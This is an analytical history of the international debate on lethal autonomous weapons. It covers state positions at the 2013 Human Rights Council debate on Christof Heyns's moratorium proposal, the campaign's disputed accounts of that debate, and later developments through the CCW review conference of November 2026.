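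Two states endorsed the moratorium. Sierra Leone repeated the wording of Heyns's recommendation almost in full, and asked whether a robot that killed a terrorism suspect outside a conflict zone would be carrying out an extrajudicial execution. Cuba supported a moratorium until an international conference could make rules. Wareham noted that Cuba's written statement had not mentioned a moratorium, so the delegation apparently added it late. Cuba mainly complained about American drone strikes, and it spoke of "drones, and other lethal autonomous robots" as if they were the same. Iran accused the United States of already using LARs in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Drones have human operators, so neither Cuba's statement nor Iran's is good evidence of a considered policy on autonomy.

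A larger group expressed concern without committing itself to either measure:

- Brazil feared that war would become trivial and that armed groups would acquire the weapons.
- Argentina, for 33 Latin American and Caribbean states, warned of an arms race, reprisals and terrorism.
- Mexico wanted legal accountability for developing and transferring the weapons as well as for using them.
- Morocco asked for a code of conduct that would balance legitimate military needs against the right to life.
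- Russia said that LARs could weaken the international legal order, and asked about their use outside combat.
- Germany proposed that states include unmanned systems in their reports to the UN Register of Conventional Arms.
- China thought that international study of the subject was at a very early stage and should continue.

France said that it did not have or intend to acquire robotic weapons that could fire on their own, and that humans must keep their role in the decision to open fire. This position was close to a national moratorium, but France did not call it one or promise to maintain it until states agreed on a framework.

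The American reply showed the limits of Wareham's approach. Stephen Townley thanked Heyns for recognising the Directive and called it a "prudent, flexible, and responsible framework for the development and use" of autonomy in weapons. The United States thus saw its policy as a way to acquire such weapons responsibly, and Townley did not endorse a moratorium. He added that some American weapons already met the basic definition in Heyns's report. For decades the United States had operated the ship-based Aegis and land-based Patriot missile defences, which can engage incoming missiles by themselves under human supervision.

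If Townley was right, a moratorium on using LARs would have required the United States to switch off an important part of its air defences. Heyns could have answered that a supervised weapon is not a LAR as long as the human override works, but he himself had doubted that an override works at machine speed. The moratorium as he drafted it did not exempt defensive systems, so the objection was serious.

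The UK was the most openly opposed. Chris Lomax told the Council that existing international law was sufficient to regulate the use of LARs, so his government had no plans to call for or support an international ban. He also insisted on a clear distinction between LARs and drones, whose human operators select and engage targets.

At the end of the session, Beatrice Fihn of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom read out the campaign's first statement to a multilateral body. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) welcomed the report, urged states to carry out its recommendations and again called them a first step towards a ban. It argued that nobody could claim existing law was adequate without first holding a public debate about the technology. It also promised to follow Heyns's recommendations to non-governmental organisations, such as raising awareness and supporting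 the expert panel.

The lobbying's influence on what governments said is hard to tell. Of the 13 countries whose diplomats attended the briefing on 19 April, seven spoke about LARs on 30 May, counting Argentina, which spoke for its region. Pakistan had attended that briefing and the side event, and had received a letter. But none of Wareham's lists of countries that campaigners met, briefed or wrote to include Sierra Leone or Cuba, the only two states to endorse the moratorium. The campaign may have reached them in other ways, or they may just have read the report.

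### The dispute over venue

Several European governments and the United States doubted that the Human Rights Council should deal with the subject. The European Union argued that international humanitarian law (IHL) governs the use of weapons, including those that select targets without a human in the loop, and that arms control bodies should therefore lead the discussion. The UK agreed that other forums were more suitable. Austria found the idea of an expert panel interesting but did not think the Council was the right framework for it. The United States wanted a forum that focused on IHL and included military and technical experts, as well as the states that were developing or considering such weapons.

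France preferred the CCW as the forum and questioned whether the UN's human rights office needed to convene a panel. It reasoned that an unlawful killing is equally unlawful whatever the weapon, so the Council had no reason to single out one technology. Heyns could reply that some of the dangers he described, such as a government using robots against demonstrators, arise outside armed conflict, where IHL does not apply. The French argument is also too broad, because it would rule out human rights bodies examining any weapon, even one that made unlawful killing easier to commit or hide.

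Brazil also suggested the CCW as a place to negotiate rules, but said the Council should still assess the weapons from its own perspective. Brazil, Switzerland and Sierra Leone supported the panel. The Organization of the Islamic Conference looked forward to more debate in the Council. Closing the discussion, Heyns said the disarmament and human rights communities should both deal with LARs.

The choice of venue also affected what states could achieve. The Council can adopt non-binding resolutions by majority vote. The CCW can produce binding law, but it works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. A government had good reason to prefer the CCW if it wanted to avoid new rules, or if it wanted a binding treaty that included the main military powers. France presented its case in the second way.

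### The campaign's account of the debate

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and its members published different counts of the states that took part in the debate. The campaign's first account, *Consensus* (2013), counted 20, including Argentina. Article 36 counted 24. In an opinion article on the Human Rights Watch website, Wareham counted 26, excluding the European Union and other regional bodies, and UNA-UK's *UN report calls for moratorium on development of Killer Robots* repeated that figure.

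Wareham's July report settled on "two dozen" and listed the speakers in a footnote, but the list includes Pakistan twice, the European Union, and Iraq and Uganda, which, according to the UN summary, spoke about Iraq's death penalty and displaced people respectively. Another footnote in the July report lists Uganda among the states that gave no view on LARs. The annex prints statements from 19 countries and three regional groups. Sweden's statement does not mention LARs, so 18 states spoke about them on their own behalf. That is still a respectable number for a first debate, and the inflated figures added little to the campaign's case.

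Wareham's article makes a more misleading claim, that no state "asked why action is needed and defended the status quo". The UK had told the Council that existing law was sufficient and that it would not support a ban, which is a defence of the legal status quo. In the July report, Wareham wrote more carefully that no state had questioned why LARs were under discussion or opposed discussing them further. The transcripts support this, since the governments that objected to the Council as the venue pointed to other forums.

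The campaign and its members also gave different accounts of what the UK had rejected. On the day of the debate, Article 36's *UK out of step with international debate on killer robots* (2013) mentioned only the UK's opposition to a ban, and quoted the group's director, Thomas Nash, calling the British position "meaningless and even disingenuous". Article 36 later wrote that the UK had also rejected a moratorium, and had isolated itself from France, Germany and the United States by doing so. The campaign's first account and Mines Action Canada (2013) also referred to both measures. In the transcript, Lomax speaks only of a ban, and Wareham's July report corrected the description to match.

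The British government rejected a moratorium less than three weeks later, on 17 June, when the Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt answered questions from the Labour MP Nia Griffith in the House of Commons. Hansard's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013) records him saying that the UK had no plans to develop LARs but would not formalise this policy in a national moratorium. He considered French and American attitudes very similar to Britain's, so he disputed that the UK was isolated, and he thought Griffith had overestimated support for a moratorium.

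Burt was right that the measure had little support. Only two states had endorsed it in Geneva, and Goose had also told RFE/RL that only a few had done so. Burt's point about isolation was fair for the United States, which had supported a moratorium or a ban no more than the UK had. It was less convincing for France, which had insisted on a human role in opening fire and had not told the Council that existing law was enough.

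Burt's legal argument was less consistent. He told MPs that robots "will not" be able to meet the requirements of IHL and that existing law should therefore prevent their development. But he also said that the law was robust enough to "regulate the development and use" of the weapons, and he reserved the right to use new technology as it evolved. Article 36 pointed out that these positions are compatible only if "regulate" means "prohibit". If the government believed that the law already prohibited LARs, it would have given up nothing by accepting a moratorium. Burt's only stated reason for refusing one was his doubt about how many other countries wanted it.

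Sweden's statement mattered to the campaign because Sweden traditionally drafts the Council's resolutions on extrajudicial killings. Campaigners wanted the next one, due in 2014, to take up Heyns's recommendations, and according to both the campaign's first account and the July report, Sweden had indicated that it would. The transcript does not support this, because the Swedish diplomat promised a resolution that would renew Heyns's mandate and contain paragraphs "on the substance of the issue", which in that passage means extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions in general.

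## What became of the recommendations, June 2013 to November 2026

### The expert panel

Heyns had asked the High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a panel that would report within a year, but no such panel appears to have met. In his next annual report to the Council, dated 1 April 2014, he wrote that the General Assembly's disarmament committee and the Office for Disarmament Affairs had considered autonomous weapons since the May debate, and that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research had started its own expert process. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reprinted the passage. Heyns did not mention a panel or repeat his call for national moratoria. He recommended only that the Council keep the subject on its agenda and "make its voice heard" while disarmament bodies worked on it.

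Campaigners had hoped that Sweden's resolution on extrajudicial executions would take up the 2013 recommendations. When the resolution came before the Council that June, the Council extended Heyns's mandate for three years but did not call for moratoria or invite the High Commissioner to convene a panel.

The nearest later equivalent to the advice Heyns had asked for came from a global commission of experts unconnected with the Council. In September 2025, twelve years after his request, the commission reported to REAIM, a series of intergovernmental conferences on military AI. According to the Canadian think tank CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, the commission wanted human responsibility built into military AI from design to use, and a permanent international dialogue on the subject. Heyns had hoped for such advice before governments and companies invested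 heavily in the technology.

### From the Council to the CCW

Heyns had left the task of proposing an international framework to the panel, and it passed to the CCW. In November 2013 the CCW's member states agreed to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts the following May on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", the term UN documents have used since. The meeting only had to discuss the subject, while the panel would have published an assessment and a proposal.

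Heyns's report probably helped bring about the CCW decision, partly because of the resistance it met. Several governments had told the Council that an arms control body should deal with the weapons, so it was hard for them to refuse when the CCW took up the issue. France, which had named the CCW as its preferred forum, chaired the November meeting. The campaign had been lobbying the same governments, so its influence is hard to separate from his. In *Shaking the Foundations*, Human Rights Watch lists the campaign's launch, Heyns's report and the CCW decision in order, without claiming that one caused the next.

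Heyns welcomed the decision as "an important and serious step forward", but he did not want the Council to drop the subject. He warned in 2014 that states were less likely to find a lasting solution if they treated the weapons as only a disarmament issue or only a human rights issue. He had seen this danger with armed drones, which states had used outside recognised conflicts.

The informal meetings led to a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. From 2024 the group worked on a "set of elements of an instrument", the closest the CCW had come to the framework Heyns wanted.

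### National moratoria

No state is known to have declared a moratorium of the kind Heyns described. Britain refused one in June 2013, and Sierra Leone and Cuba, which endorsed the idea in Geneva, do not appear to have adopted one. Human Rights Watch had urged governments to adopt moratoria as a first step, but a year later *Shaking the Foundations* dropped that request and recommended a treaty ban, national bans and attention to human rights in international discussions.

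The United States kept the policy that Heyns had called a form of moratorium, Directive 3000.09, and issued a revised version on 25 January 2023. The directive still requires senior officials to approve most lethal autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and it still allows the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review when the military need is urgent. The revision also added an exemption from review for supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles against attacking equipment. A company could therefore still get permission to build a weapon whose development Heyns wanted states to suspend.

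In 2012 the Pentagon's restraint amounted to having no plans for such weapons. Wareham told the American ambassador in 2013 that US restraint would be hard to sustain if other countries deployed them. President Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy abandoned the aim of restraint without waiting for a treaty to fail. According to CIGI, it vowed that America would dominate autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo on speeding up the Pentagon's adoption of AI.

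### The human rights argument

*Shaking the Foundations* came out in May 2014, the month of the first CCW experts' meeting. Bonnie Docherty, who had led the work on *Losing Humanity*, wrote it with students at Harvard's clinic. She examined the use of force outside armed conflict, which Heyns had treated only briefly, and asked how an autonomous weapon would perform in police work.

Human rights law allows the police to kill only if three conditions are met together. Force must be necessary to protect life, officers must have exhausted the alternatives, and the amount of force must be proportionate to the threat. Docherty argued that a robot would have difficulty with each:

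- To judge whether force is necessary, an officer reads a person's tone of voice, face and posture. A robot might misread them, and people who do not know how to behave in front of a machine might seem threatening without meaning to.
- Officers can often end a standoff by talking, which requires an appeal to the other person's reason and emotions. Docherty saw little prospect of a robot that could do this or take a prisoner.
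- Proportionate force depends on circumstances such as a suspect's mental state and demands, and nobody can program a response to every combination in advance.

The first point, about suspects' behaviour, is a good one because better sensors would not remove the problem. The other two rest on what roboticists expected in 2014. Much of *Losing Humanity* had similarly rested on the robots of 2012. Docherty acknowledged that a robot would not respond to a threat in fear or anger, but said it would also lack people's natural inhibition against killing.

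Docherty's second argument concerned the right to a remedy, which obliges states to prosecute serious violations and gives victims a claim to compensation. She added that American law poses a practical obstacle because it generally protects defence contractors from lawsuits over the design of weapons the government has approved. She quoted Heyns's statement that a weapon for which nobody can be responsible should be considered "unethical and unlawful", but did not discuss his suggestions for closing the gap in responsibility. Her third argument, on dignity, relied heavily on paragraph 94 of his report and on his view that the moral question overrides any technical benefit.

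Heyns moved towards a ban. He spoke about human rights law at the CCW experts' meeting in May 2014. In February 2016 he and Maina Kiai, the Special Rapporteur on freedom of assembly, reported to the Council on how the police should manage demonstrations. They recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that "require no meaningful human control". The 2013 recommendations, which did not use that phrase, had asked states to suspend a whole class of weapons and left open whether some might eventually be acceptable. Heyns now recommended a permanent ban on part of that class. He left office later in 2016.

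His reasons changed too. In 2013 he had stressed that the person who kills ought to deliberate and bear the moral burden, but his later writing put more weight on the person killed. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Human Rights Watch quoted his view that letting machines decide when to use force reduces people to objects, to "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". This argument does not depend on whether a commander has accepted responsibility, so it avoids one difficulty in paragraph 94. It is still open to Heller's objection about older weapons, because a landmine also kills without any consideration of its victim. Supporters of a ban can reply that most states have outlawed anti-personnel mines, although those states did so mainly because the mines harm civilians.

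In 2018, General Comment No. 36 set out how the Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the main treaty on civil and political rights, interprets the right to life. It said that states should not develop autonomous weapons and put them into operation unless their use has been shown to comply with that right and with other international law. This is closer to Heyns's 2013 position than to a ban, because it places the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon. Unlike his moratorium, the comment also mentions development. The Human Rights Council returned to the subject in October 2022, when it asked its advisory committee to study the human rights implications of new military technologies.

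Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published a second report on human rights, *A Hazard to Human Rights*, in April 2025, just before the General Assembly's first meeting on autonomous weapons. It examines the weapons under six principles and obligations: the three from the 2014 report, plus peaceful assembly, privacy and non-discrimination. Docherty said in the clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the weapons would spread from war to policing and border control. Human Rights Watch counted officials from 96 countries at the General Assembly meeting, held in New York that May.

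By then Human Rights Watch was asking states to "prohibit and regulate" the weapons. In 2012 it had wanted a ban on all fully autonomous weapons, but it now accepted Heyns's point that different systems might need different treatment, and that a treaty could prohibit some and set rules for others. Heyns had also moved closer to its position, having come to favour a prohibition where humans lacked meaningful control.

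### The experts' text of September 2026

The CCW experts finished their work in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed parts of the text they adopted. The text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. But the organisation accused Russia, the United States and other states of weakening provisions that had wide support.

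Several of the cuts removed points that Heyns had raised. An earlier draft covered all international law, but the final version covers only international humanitarian law, so it leaves out the human rights rules that apply to policing. Heyns had warned of this in 2014. States also removed a reference to ethical considerations, although Heyns had thought the ethical question came before all others. They dropped traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system came to act, which would have served the same purpose as his proposal to record every use. They also cut references to design and development, leaving a gap like the one in his own proposed moratorium.

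Heyns had also wanted states to be more open about their weapons reviews. In January 2026 the draft still described these reviews and its other measures for preventing harm as steps "in addition to" states' legal obligations. Human Rights Watch (2026) objected that the law already requires many states to carry out reviews.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Human Rights Watch had been asking since January for a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. Its 12 November release, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Heyns had wanted the High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene the panel. Volker Türk, who held that post in 2026, called on 13 November for binding rules and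 said that "a machine must never have the power to decide" whether a person lives, according to Semblen's *UN Geneva talks on autonomous weapons rules* (2026), a comparison of press coverage.

Human Rights Watch had originally wanted a ban before any army had the weapons, but that was probably no longer possible. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the campaign now called Stop Killer Robots, said that forces were deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) described the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with humans still remotely in control. Both may be right about different systems, and whether armies already have autonomous weapons depends heavily on the definition, as the Harpy had already shown in 2013.

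Most states wanted a treaty. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's parties, a majority. The two figures measure different things, since a government can support a binding instrument in principle without wanting to start negotiating it at once. Neither majority could force a decision, because the CCW works by consensus.

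Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. It did not want observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, to speak, according to press reports that Semblen collected. In the same reports, the United States, Russia and Israel argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, as Britain had in May 2013. The United States proposed five years of talks on a non-binding agreement. The conference chair, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, proposed two years to produce a binding protocol. Britain, Germany and France suggested negotiations that would leave open whether the result would be legally binding. Seven other countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed launching negotiations on rules to keep killing under human control.

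The delegates reached a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that they agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The experts will continue to work by consensus. The compromise combined the chair's timetable with the European proposal on legal force.

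Reporters differed on who was to blame. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) said that Russia had blocked formal negotiations, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weaker text to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The second account fits the proposals better because the American plan had ruled out a binding result from the start, although Russia caused the most visible delays.

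The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward, in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). It had some grounds, because the experts had previously worked only on elements of an instrument and now had to draft one. Human Rights Watch's Verity Coyle called the outcome disappointing. Beatrice Fihn, who had read out the campaign's first statement to the Council in 2013 and now ran the advocacy group Lex International, said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

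The mandate could still produce the agreed framework Heyns asked for, since he had not insisted on a treaty. But he had also wanted states to stop testing, producing and using the weapons until they agreed on a framework. The 2026 decision includes no such pause, so governments can keep building and deploying them while the experts draft.
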